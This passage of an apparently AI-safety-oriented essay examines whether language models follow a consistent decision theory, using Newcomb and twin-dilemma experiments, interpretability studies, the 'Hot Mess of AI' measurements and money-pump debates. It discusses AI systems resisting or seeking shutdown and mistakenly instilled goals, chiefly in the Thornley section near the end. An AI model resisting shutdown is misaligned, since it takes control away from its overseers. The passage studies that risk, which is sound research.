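Switching to two boxes can be more principled than holding firm, because EDT now favours one box only if the predictor is almost perfect. If m is the predictor's accuracy, one box is worth 1,001m and two boxes 1,000 + 1,001(1 − m), so m must exceed 2001/2002, or about 99.95%. DeepSeek assumed 99% and took both boxes, as EDT recommends at that accuracy. Grok worked out roughly the same values, about $990 for one box and $1,010 for two, but still took one. CDT, EDT and FDT would all take both, so Grok seems to have recalled its answer rather than derived it. Claude's refusal to switch is easier to defend, because its reasoning assumed that a one-boxer would find the $1,001, as with a near-perfect predictor.

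In the same conversations, every model that answered the smoking lesion problem chose to smoke, though Kimi did so with low confidence. FDT predicts this combination of one-boxing and smoking, but a model that had memorised the popular answers to these two famous puzzles would also produce it, so the pair is weaker evidence for FDT than it seems.

### Choices against a similar player

The 2025 survey also mentions pilot results in which models cooperated in the twin prisoner's dilemma less often than they took one box. Kundu and colleagues have since tested such choices more systematically. Before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, they told nine models how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten answers at each level.

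| Model | Choices as stated similarity rises | Theory that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100% | EDT or FDT |
| GPT-5.4 mini | defects at every level | CDT |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperation peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls to zero | none of the three |
| GPT-4o | mixes both choices at every level | none of the three |

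When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for recent models across one-shot social dilemmas. The cooperation in the table therefore comes from the similarity signal, not from a general habit of being nice. The models' written reasoning also supports this, since it often relied on the two players reasoning alike and rarely on the welfare of both.

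GPT-4o took one box in the 2025 survey, but the November 2024 version that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated only some of the time with a player it was told was 100% similar. The comparison is rough, because the survey included one conversation with GPT-4o and may have used a different version. Still, it shows that a model's answer to Newcomb's problem may be a poor predictor of its choices in a game with the same structure.

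Differences between the six cooperating models are weaker evidence. These models reached full cooperation at similarities between 60% and 80%, but "70% similar" is ambiguous. Most models that calculated an expected value assumed that a player who didn't copy their choice would defect. With the fairground payoffs, cooperating is then worth 2b − 1 at similarity b and defecting is worth 0, so EDT favours cooperation above 50%. A few models assumed that a player who didn't copy their choice would do the opposite, which raises the threshold to 75%. Two models can therefore both follow EDT but start cooperating at different similarities.

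Models also cooperated less when a game had more than two players. A single decision rule could explain this, since every other player now has to make the same choice as the model. If each does so independently with probability 0.9, four other players will all match the model only about 66% of the time.

Other results are harder to reconcile with one rule. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the same relationship as a degree of difference instead of similarity. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that represented random noise. These models seem to react partly to the word "similarity", whereas a model applying a decision theory would use only what the score implies about the other player's choice.

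### Ten stories with one structure

The Kimi experiment is a better source of stories for disguising a decision problem. It used 32 twin dilemmas about price cards, fishing boats, satellites and haikus, and the researchers picked prompts on which the untrained model cooperated at different rates. The stories weren't equivalent, so the different rates may not reflect a patchwork of habits. Some gave a payoff of 2 for defecting against a cooperator and others gave 10. With a payoff of 10, EDT favours cooperation only if the copy makes the same choice more than 11/12 of the time, compared with 3/4 for a payoff of 2. Some prompts also included a warning that the copy might choose differently.

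A usable test would hold these things constant. Five of its stories could involve copies: the prisoner's dilemma by name, price cards, a fishing lake, a shared quota of server requests, and two haikus scored by whether they mention a river. The other five would involve predictors. Newcomb's problem has exactly the fairground payoffs if the opaque box holds $2 or nothing, the open box holds $1, and playing costs $1.

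| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $2 − $1 = $1 | $0 − $1 = −$1 |
| Take two boxes | $3 − $1 = $2 | $1 − $1 = $0 |

One of the five stories would name the puzzle, and the other four would disguise it. In one disguise, a wholesaler has already shipped a $2 crate if it predicted that the agent would not also claim a $1 rebate. At least one story should come up in the middle of a longer job, where the model chooses by using a tool and isn't asked for an opinion. Avoiding the usual vocabulary isn't enough to hide the puzzle. None of the 32 Kimi prompts contained "prisoner", "cooperate" or "Newcomb", yet the model reliably recognised the structure.

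Every prompt should also state how often the other party matched past agents who cooperated and, separately, how often it matched those who defected. Without these rates, an agent that already knew exactly how often it cooperates would learn nothing about its copy from its own choice, and EDT would tell it to defect. Each story has two versions, one with both rates at 95% and one with both at 60%. Treating one-boxing as cooperation, EDT recommends cooperating at 95%, where the expected payoff is 0.9 for cooperating and 0.1 for defecting, and defecting at 60%, where the payoffs are 0.2 and 0.8. CDT recommends defecting in both versions.

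Sampling each version eleven times gives 220 answers and prevents ties. For each match rate, the score is the number of story pairs, out of 45, in which the majority choices agree.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stories with cooperation at 95% | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Stories with cooperation at 60% | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10, the same five |
| Average cooperation | 50% | 50% |
| Agreeing pairs at each rate | 45 of 45 | 20 of 45 |

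Suppose each model's answer to a given version is the same in all eleven samples. An average score wouldn't distinguish the two models. Model 1's answers change with the match rate but not with the story, as they should if it has one evidential rule. Model 2's answers change only with the story, so its habits haven't merged. If one story broke Model 1's pattern, its count would fall from 45 to 36, and if two did, it would fall to 29, so even a single leftover habit is easy to spot.

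High agreement alone doesn't show that a model applies one decision theory. A model that cooperates in every version also scores 45, but none of the three theories recommends cooperating at 60%, so the model has one very broad habit. Repeated samples are also needed, because a model that tossed a coin for every answer would average 22.5 agreeing pairs, close to Model 2's score. The coin-tossing model would usually cooperate in three to eight of the eleven samples of each version, while Model 2 cooperates in all or none.

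Model 2's five cooperative stories must also include both copies and predictors. A CDT agent that valued its copy's payoff as much as its own would cooperate with every copy, because it would give up 1 so that the copy gets 2. It would take two boxes from every predictor, because a predictor gains nothing. This agent would follow a single rule and still score 20 of 45 at both match rates.

The test can also measure how often a model's choices depart from the decision theory it says it accepts. A tester would ask the same model, in fresh conversations, which theory it accepts. If it names FDT and the stories make clear that the matches come from a shared procedure or a prediction of it, the model should cooperate in all ten stories at 95%, and each defection counts as a departure from FDT.

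## Whether ordinary training and greater ability make behaviour more consistent

The ten-story test measures a finished model, so it doesn't show whether the model's habits would have merged if its developer had trained it for longer or made it larger. One reason to expect them to merge is that a general procedure takes up less room in a network than many special cases do.

### The argument from economy of storage

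A table of every sum of two whole numbers that comes to at most 1,000 has about 500,000 entries. Column addition needs only the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it also works for larger sums. A neural network has a fixed number of weights for everything it learns. A procedure that produces many right answers from few weights leaves more for other tasks, so training that keeps lowering the network's error should come to favour it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) draws the same contrast, saying that memorisation may suffice for a limited set of problems, while an algorithm generalises and scales efficiently to new ones.

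The fairground model could likewise store one habit for price cards, another for fishing lakes and a third for boxes with money in them. Or it could estimate how likely the other party is to match its choice and work out the expected value of each option. That single procedure would cover all three stories and any new ones.

The argument holds only if storage is scarce. A larger model has more room for special cases, so greater size may weaken the pressure towards a single rule while longer training strengthens it. The general procedure must also score at least as well as the habits it replaces. If training rewards undercutting in price wars and one-boxing in puzzles, two separate habits will score better than any rule that treats the cases alike. Training also changes the weights in small steps that mostly lower the error, so a network with a good collection of heuristics may have no path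 of steady improvement to a general procedure.

### What networks learn when one algorithm would do

Arithmetic should be a good case for the argument that training makes behaviour more consistent, because an exact algorithm exists and nearly every example in the training text agrees with it. Nikankin and colleagues looked for such an algorithm inside four language models, including Llama 3 8B, using problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem and checked whether the model's answer changed. The components that affected the answer accounted for 96% of the model's performance.

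About 200 neurons per layer in these components did most of the computation, and most of them responded to a simple numerical pattern. One neuron was active on subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180. Others were active when the first number was even. Each neuron slightly raised the probability of answers that fit its pattern, and 158 became the most probable answer because it fit many patterns. Nikankin and colleagues could classify 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation by the pattern they responded to. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the matching problems fell by 29% on average, from a starting level of 95%. The other heuristics made up for much of the loss.

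They also followed one model, Pythia 6.9B, through training. It already used heuristics at 23,000 steps, the first checkpoint where it did arithmetic well, and these developed gradually until training ended at 143,000 steps. At every checkpoint, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. If an algorithm had been running alongside the heuristics, the model would still have got some answers right, so it doesn't seem to have been forming one.

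This doesn't prove that networks always learn heuristics instead of general algorithms. Small networks trained only on modular addition do learn a general algorithm, sometimes in an abrupt shift called grokking. The four models also read a number such as 226 as one unit, which hides the digits that column addition works on, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models reading single digits might behave differently. Still, the result means we can't assume that a network that succeeds at a task with one correct procedure has learned that procedure.

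A model's accuracy on a problem can depend heavily on how the problem is written. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. These were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and they saw only one example and had to answer immediately.

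For each format, de Varda and colleagues picked out the 1% of units that contributed most to the model's answers. About a quarter of the units in the digit set were also in the English set, and vice versa, compared with about 1% expected by chance. The shared units made up 14.5% of all the units in either set. The models therefore reused some units across formats, though most were specific to one format. Models with more overlap were better at English sums (r = 0.75).

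*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) finds that in three Llama models, most of the neurons shared between arithmetic in digits, words and program code fit the same broad type of heuristic in every format. A network can therefore save capacity by sharing heuristics across formats without ever building an algorithm. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports a similar mix of heuristics for comparing quantities.

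De Varda and colleagues suggest that their method extends to other kinds of reasoning. A price war and a named prisoner's dilemma are also one problem in two formats, so a researcher could find the units a model uses for the named dilemma and measure how strongly the price war engages them. In the arithmetic study, the model almost always answered wrongly when engagement was low, but high engagement did not reliably predict a right answer. The method would therefore be better at showing that two habits are still separate than at showing that they have merged.

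### Why predicting text doesn't require one view

Authors give the same answer to 226 − 68 but different answers to Newcomb's problem. To predict text well, a model has to continue a LessWrong post in favour of taking one box and many philosophy articles in favour of taking two. The efficient way to do this is to work out who is probably writing and continue as that person would. The model then follows a single procedure but still reproduces each author's decision rule.

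Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, an unreviewed preprint, turns this into a small theorem. Two authors write equal shares of a body of text. One always asserts a claim and the other always denies it. There are two styles, and each author uses a favourite style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ measures how closely style goes with identity. If ρ is 0.6, the first author writes 80% of the time in style 1 and the second writes 80% of the time in style 2. By Bayes' rule, a text in style 1 comes from the first author with probability

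(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The best possible predictor therefore gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in style 1 and 0.2 in style 2. If a share in the claim pays 1 when the claim is true, a bettor can exploit the gap by selling the model a share for 0.8 in style 1 and buying it back for 0.2 in style 2.

| Bettor's position | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Sells one share at 0.80 | −0.20 | +0.80 |
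| Buys one share at 0.20 | +0.80 | −0.20 |
| Total | +0.60 | +0.60 |

The theorem gives the guaranteed profit as ρ, or 0.6, which is correct if the bettor trades one share on each side. But the preprint's definition of profit caps the total number of shares bought and sold at one. The bettor can then trade only half a share on each side, so the arbitrage profit is 0.3. This is also the distance from each price to 0.5, the nearest price that both styles could have in common.

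Training would push a model away from giving the same probability in both styles. Next-word training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. A model that answered 0.5 in both styles would have an average loss of 1 bit per claim, while one that answered 0.8 in one style and 0.2 in the other would average about 0.72 bits. More data and a larger network would only bring the model closer to the inconsistent answers that minimise this loss.

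Dragonevskiy accepts that it is rational for a model to treat style as evidence about the author when it predicts training text, but argues that the situation changes once people use the model. A user's choice of language or format is no evidence about whether a claim is true, so it shouldn't affect the probability the model gives that claim. On this reading, the problem is that the developer trained the model to simulate authors and then used it as an adviser, not that the model made an error in probability.

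The reply holds only for wordings that mean the same thing. The theorem covers only the first stage of training, so it doesn't rule out the gap being closed in the later, reward-based stage. Some of the gap seems to survive in small chat models. Dragonevskiy compared the probabilities that Qwen2.5 models gave in a Russian yes/no format and an English true/false format. The average guaranteed profit per unit staked was 0.151 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.021 for the one with 3 billion and 0.064 for the one with 7 billion, so it didn't fall steadily with size. Dragonevskiy found this pattern only after the preregistered measure, which covered conflicts within a single format, had come out near zero. He accepts that a match found afterwards doesn't test the theorem.

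### Whether a next-word predictor could ever be coherent

A model could respond the same way to every wording of a question and still contradict itself. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein assumes that the probabilities a model gives to possible answers depend only on what the questions mean and are consistent across questions. Contradictions can still arise when the model has to turn those probabilities into one answer. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and the model divides its confidence between three forecasts.

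| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Forecast 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Forecast 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each forecast is coherent. If the model always gives its likeliest answer, it follows forecast 1 on A and on B, because the other two forecasts disagree with each other. On "A or B" those two agree, and their combined weight is 0.6, so the model gives their answer instead. It will then pay $30 for a bet that returns $100 if A is true, pay $40 for the same bet on B, and sell the bet on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel, so it loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same doubts would average the forecasts and give 21% for A, 25% for B and their sum, 46%, for "A or B".

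Goldstein extends the argument to preferences. A model that divides its confidence between several rankings can have cyclic preferences, through the same voting effect that Chawla and colleagues used to explain cycles in real models.

"Never" is too strong a conclusion. In Goldstein's analysis, the model is incoherent only if the most likely forecast has a weight below one half. Above that, that forecast's answer wins on every question and the model is coherent. Goldstein replies that predictors tend to stay uncertain, because spreading their confidence makes them more accurate on varied text. But a predictor that produces one word at a time could still average the forecasts internally and put nearly all its probability on the answers 21%, 25% and 46%. The result also applies mainly to questions in separate conversations. Within a single conversation, the model can read its earlier answers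 and adjust, so Goldstein allows that a conversation might have the coherence of an agent even if the underlying model doesn't.

### Whether more capable systems fail more consistently

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argues that intelligence makes an agent less coherent, which is the opposite of the economy argument. He calls this the hot mess theory and tested it by surveying 14 scientists he knew. Four of them listed 60 machine-learning models, organisms, people and institutions. One group then ranked them all by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence, partly by judging how well a single fixed utility function would explain each one's behaviour. Within each category, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence.

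The survey measures opinion, and its participants disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that clever agents may look incoherent only because people understand fewer of their plans. He also acknowledges that the trend could reverse if sufficiently intelligent agents examined their own behaviour and made it more consistent.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinion with measurement. (Sohl-Dickstein is one of the authors, and the conference ICLR included *The Hot Mess of AI* in its 2026 programme.) They ran the same model on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

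error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is the scatter of individual runs around that average. Error incoherence is the share of error that comes from scatter, with both sums taken over all the questions:

error incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error.

Coding tasks are the simplest case. Each unit test, an automatic check of one piece of a program's behaviour, counts as 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. If the model passes a test with probability p, its mean squared error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Two models with the same average score can therefore have very different proportions of bias and variance in their error.

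| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates on two tests | 100% and 0% | 50% and 50% |
| Total error | 1 | 1 |
| Squared bias | 1 | 0.5 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.5 |
| Error incoherence | 0 | 0.5 |

For multiple-choice questions, the main version of the measure compares probability distributions. If y puts all its probability on the correct option and f is the model's distribution on one run, then

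E[CE(y, f)] = D(y ‖ f̄) + E[D(f̄ ‖ f)].

CE is cross-entropy, the penalty that next-word training also uses, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The reference distribution f̄ comes from averaging the logarithms of the model's probabilities over all runs and rescaling. The first term on the right stands in for squared bias and the second for variance. Two other ways of splitting the error gave similar results.

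The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and versions of Qwen3 with up to 32 billion parameters. They date from summer 2025, well before today's strongest models. They were tested on science questions (GPQA), the MMLU exam, repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

Error incoherence rose on every kind of task as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Questions that prompt long reasoning also tend to be hard, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Errors were more incoherent in attempts of above-median length than in shorter ones, although accuracy was about the same. However, a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers to one question reduced it more. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance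 fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change.

In the Qwen3 family on MMLU, the effect of model size on consistency varied with question difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy.

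Another experiment removed any doubt about the goal. Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b).

Here b is the lowest point and A sets the shape of the bowl, which was about 50 times as steep in one direction as in another. Each network learned to predict the optimiser's next step, written out as digits, and then had to descend using its own predictions. Larger networks got closer to the bottom, but their bias shrank faster than their variance. For example, if squared bias fell from 10 to 1 while variance fell from 10 to 5, total error would drop from 20 to 6 and error incoherence would rise from 50% to 83%. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they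 learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

### Two objections to the study

One critic objected that the measure has little to do with pursuing a goal. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything has an error incoherence of zero. A very accurate model with a squared bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand has an error incoherence close to 1, even though it almost always achieves its goal. Deliberate randomness also counts as incoherence, even in games such as poker, where the best strategy includes it.

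Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken model. He replied that the study concerns the form of failures, not their number, and that developers reduce total error without caring how it divides. He argued that if the superb model did pursue a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, the goal would probably differ from run to run. That is reassuring about accidental goals, but, as he acknowledged, the argument doesn't cover a goal that training instilled by mistake.

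The same critic accused the paper of selective emphasis, since larger models were no less coherent in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein answered that error incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three main comparisons and that the third was mixed. But those two were the opinion survey and the bowl experiment, and only the mixed comparison measured language models. He also conceded that the accompanying blog post contained sloppy passages. In the revised version, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as "inconsistent".

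A second critic accepted the correlation with reasoning length but questioned its cause. On many questions, perhaps only one or two options have a short, plausible justification, while a long chain of argument can lead to any option. Longer attempts would then scatter over more answers because of how the question is built, even among attempts at the same question. Sohl-Dickstein has called the link with length extremely robust, and it did appear on every task, but that doesn't establish whether long reasoning causes the scatter.

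### What error incoherence implies for a shared decision rule

The ten-story test shows how far this measure is from the question of consolidation. Take the versions in which the other party matches the agent 95% of the time, and count EDT's recommendation, cooperation, as correct. (Someone has to choose a theory first, because bias has no meaning without a correct answer.)

| | Cooperation at a 95% match rate | Error incoherence |
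|---|---|---|
| Patchwork of fixed habits | always in five stories, never in the other five | 0 |
| Coin toss | half the time in every story | 0.5 |
| EDT with an occasional slip | nine times in ten in every story | 0.9 |

The model with a patchwork of habits has the lowest error incoherence score because it repeats each of its mistakes exactly. The model that follows one rule has the highest score because its few mistakes are random. So a change in error incoherence, in either direction, is not evidence about whether a model's habits are consolidating into one rule.

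The findings on length matter for predicting behaviour from a known rule. A model might apply EDT faithfully to a short question about price cards and still end a day-long negotiation differently on each run, because small variations add up. Averaging many runs would remove most of the EDT model's slips, but a model with a patchwork of decision habits would still show all of them.

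## What inconsistency costs an agent in theory

An agent with a patchwork of fixed habits makes the same mistakes on every run, so anyone who knows those habits could repeatedly profit at its expense. Philosophers use this kind of loss to argue that an agent's preferences should be consistent. Some writers on AI go further and predict that advanced systems will have consistent preferences, because capable systems won't keep taking avoidable losses.

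### A cent for every swap

AI Impacts describes an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose the agent has an apple and a dollar, and will pay one cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers. A dealer trades it a quince for the apple, then a pear for the quince, then an apple for the pear.

| | Fruit | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Start | apple | $1.00 |
| After one swap | quince | $0.99 |
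| After two swaps | pear | $0.98 |
| After three swaps (one round) | apple | $0.97 |
| After 10 rounds | apple | $0.70 |
| After 33 rounds | apple | $0.01 |

An agent that ranked apple above pear and pear above quince would pay for two swaps at most, from quince to pear to apple, and then stop.

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* argues that the dealer's scheme works only on an agent that treats every offer as its last. Suppose the agent knows that the dealer will make just three offers and that a refusal ends the dealing. If it accepted the pear at the second offer, it would pay to trade the pear for an apple at the third, and so end up with an apple. It therefore buys the quince for a cent at the first offer, refuses the pear, and keeps the quince, which it prefers to the apple it brought.

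There are also pumps that work despite foresight. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, constructed one, and Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a pump in which the dealer asks for the fee first. With the same fruit, the offers are:

1. Pay one cent, keep the apple, and the dealing ends.
2. If not, swap the apple for a pear at no charge, and the dealing ends.
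3. If not, swap the apple for a quince at no charge.

The agent would accept the third offer, because it prefers a quince to an apple. The second offer is therefore effectively a choice between a pear and a quince, and the agent would take the pear. That makes the first offer a choice between a pear and an apple that costs a cent, and the agent pays the cent for the apple. If it had refused all three offers, it would have kept the apple without paying. Gustafsson shows that when small changes in money don't alter the agent's preferences, a longer version of the scheme can cost it over a million dollars.

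An agent that violates independence can fall into a similar trap. Someone might prefer $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, yet prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Suppose this person holds a ticket for the one-in-three chance, settled in two stages. The ticket has a two-in-three chance of surviving a first draw, and if it does, a coin toss decides whether it wins the $3 million. If the ticket survives the draw, a dealer will offer $1 million in place of the toss, and the person will accept. Before the draw, the ticket therefore amounts to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which the person likes less than the original one-in-three chance of $3 million. So the person will pay a small fee in advance to stop the dealer from making the offer, even though refusing it would cost nothing.

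### From avoidable loss to expected utility

The argument that runs from these losses to a prediction about AI has three premises:

1. If an agent's preferences violate completeness, transitivity, independence or continuity, some series of offers will lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free, even if it knows all the offers in advance.
2. An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility.
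3. Sufficiently advanced AI systems won't accept losses of this kind.

It follows that sufficiently advanced AI systems can be represented as maximising expected utility.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of the argument. In his version, a large family of theorems supports the first two premises together. On this view, if an agent isn't visibly defeating its own purposes, an observer can describe it as having consistent probabilities and utilities.

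Gustafsson defends the first premise axiom by axiom, but his conclusion is that rationality requires the axioms, so he doesn't need the third premise. He relies instead on two principles: it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free, and preferences that would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. Under the second principle, it doesn't matter whether anyone will ever meet such a dealer, and he explicitly doesn't claim that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. That is reasonable in a theory of rationality, but a forecast about AI systems depends on how often such dealers turn up and how the system responds to them.

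His premise lists also show how much rests on completeness.

| Requirement | Does the pump assume complete preferences? |
|---|---|
| No cycles of strict preference | no |
| Independence, weak form: mixing the same third option into both sides never reverses a preference | no |
| Transitivity, including indifference | yes |
| Independence, the form that expected-utility theory needs | yes |
| Continuity | yes, and the argument is only "almost" a money pump |

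Continuity comes last because an agent that violates it gets something for its money. The agent pays a fixed sum for a chance of something better, however small that chance becomes, so the dealer runs a tiny risk of having to provide it.

### Thornley's objection

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem proves what Yudkowsky's version needs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the axioms with expected utility but does not involve losses or exploitation, and neither does a similar theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's probabilities, and an agent that meets those constraints can still have incomplete preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy for acting on observations is worse than some alternative unless it maximises expected utility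 under some set of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

One critic replied with a short theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every swap between two states of the world, and the prices around any loop of swaps never add up to more than zero. If the agent would pay to go from the first state to a second, and from the second to a third, then it would not pay to go from the third back to the first. Thornley accepted the theorem, but it rules out only cycles. As the critic himself pointed out, it also assumes that the agent's preferences have no gaps, since the agent has a price for every swap.

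The dispute is therefore about completeness, which is also the axiom most relevant to whether scattered habits merge into one rule. An agent that has to rank every pair of options, including pairs that no habit covers, needs some general way to produce rankings. Gustafsson compares such an agent to a calculator, which works out sums instead of storing the answers.

Thornley's example of a preference gap involves a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. The agent doesn't prefer either one, and adding or removing a dollar doesn't change that. If the agent were exactly indifferent, a dollar would make it prefer one of them. Suppose the agent has the egg. A dealer offers to swap it for the album, then to swap the album for the egg less a dollar. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, so it might accept both and end up with the egg it started with and one dollar less.

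However, the agent doesn't have to trade B for A-minus. Thornley proposes a rule that the agent never chooses an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up A for B, the rule forbids A-minus, so the agent keeps B, the album.

He also shows that the rule never makes the agent choose against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it foresees the offers. Suppose the agent turns down A and then has to choose between X and Y. The rule could make it choose against its preferences only if it prefers X to Y but the rule forbids X for being worse than A. Because its strict preferences are transitive, Y is then also worse than A. An agent with foresight would have seen that both options were worse than A and kept A.

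### Gustafsson's pump for completeness

Gustafsson agrees that the two-step scheme is a poor way to exploit anyone, since the dealer may just end up trading an album for an egg. His own money pump has four offers. The agent starts with the egg, and the dealing ends once the agent accepts an offer.

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

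The pump relies on a principle of precaution, under which an agent shouldn't go on to a later choice if that could leave it with something worse than what it can have now and couldn't bring anything better. At the fourth offer the agent may do either thing, because it has no ranking between the egg and the album less a dollar. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with the album less a dollar, which is worse than the album, and couldn't get it anything it prefers to the album. So it would accept the third offer. The second offer would then be a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and again the agent might take either. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost it $2 instead of $1 and couldn't get it anything it prefers to the egg less $1, so it pays $1 for an egg it already had.

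Thornley's rule breaks this chain in two places. An agent that follows it won't accept the album minus a dollar after refusing the album, and won't pay $2 for its egg after refusing to pay $1. The agent can refuse all four offers and be sure of leaving with the egg and all its money.

Gustafsson discusses a closely related rule, under which an agent follows the plan it has adopted unless it prefers to deviate. He concedes that his completeness pump would fail if rationality required following this rule, but he thinks it doesn't. By the fourth offer, he argues, the plain album is no longer available, so the agent's earlier refusal of it has no bearing on the choice, and the agent could rationally take the album less a dollar.

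He may be right about that, and the completeness pump may be sound as philosophy, but it doesn't support the prediction that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences. A system that has the rule can keep following it as long as it has no reason to drop it, even if rationality doesn't require the rule. Since the rule protects the system from loss and never requires it to act against a preference, the prospect of loss gives it no reason to fill the gaps in its preferences.

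### Whether gaps are worth filling in advance

Another reply is that an agent with gaps in its preferences misses gains even if nobody exploits it. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue this in *Why Not Subagents?*, reversing a position Wentworth held four years earlier. They picture the agent as two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a trade.

| | David's utility | John's utility |
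|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they can't rank anchovy against either. John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability, chosen so that the expected amount of anchovy stays the same.

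Suppose 20 of 100 pizzas start as mushroom and come with an offer of anchovy, while the other 80 start as anchovy and come with an offer of pepperoni.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 80 | 0 | 260 | 120 |
| Both always give way | 0 | 20 | 80 | 220 | 260 |
| John always gives way, David with probability 1/4 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 280 | 140 |

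David would reject the contract in the second row, but both parties would gain from the one in the third. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps of this kind in its preferences has an incentive to fill them, by making commitments or modifying itself, and that only a utility maximiser has no such incentive.

They list several weaknesses in their argument. John and David may disagree about which offers are coming, and then there might be no contract that suits both. John and David also plan ahead when they sign the contract but, oddly, consider only the current pizza when they trade.

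Thornley's reply builds on that second weakness. If the pair can see that anchovy will lead to pepperoni, they can accept anchovy as a step on the way. Neither is worse off for doing so, and their preference gaps remain. If they can't see it, they don't know they have missed anything and have no reason to change. Either way, the system itself has no motive to complete its preferences.

One case survives this reply, and Wentworth and Lorell mention it: a far-sighted designer, or a training process, might shape the preferences of a short-sighted system. That is a realistic description of how developers make AI systems. Even then, filling a gap helps only if some series of offers are more common than others. Suppose that half the time, choosing the album would later have led to an egg plus a dollar, and half the time, choosing the egg would later have led to an album plus a dollar. If the system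 chooses the egg with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. If the split were 60 to 40, always choosing the album would reduce the misses to 40%. A system with foresight wouldn't miss any. The argument therefore predicts that training will fill the gaps that its own mix of tasks makes costly, and a gap that seldom costs anything in training could remain.

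### Petersen's theorems and the cost of a long memory

Thornley is interested in gaps because he hopes to build AI systems that neither resist nor seek being shut down, and a system that does not rank a long run of activity against a short one might do neither. If gaps led to avoidable losses, the proposal would be unstable.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, written in 2023, offers theorems meant to show that an agent can have incomplete preferences without being predictably worse off for it. If an agent follows Petersen's choice rule, no other sequence of actions is predictably better by its own preferences, so it has nothing to gain from a contract like John and David's. The results apply to a series of choices of any size or complexity.

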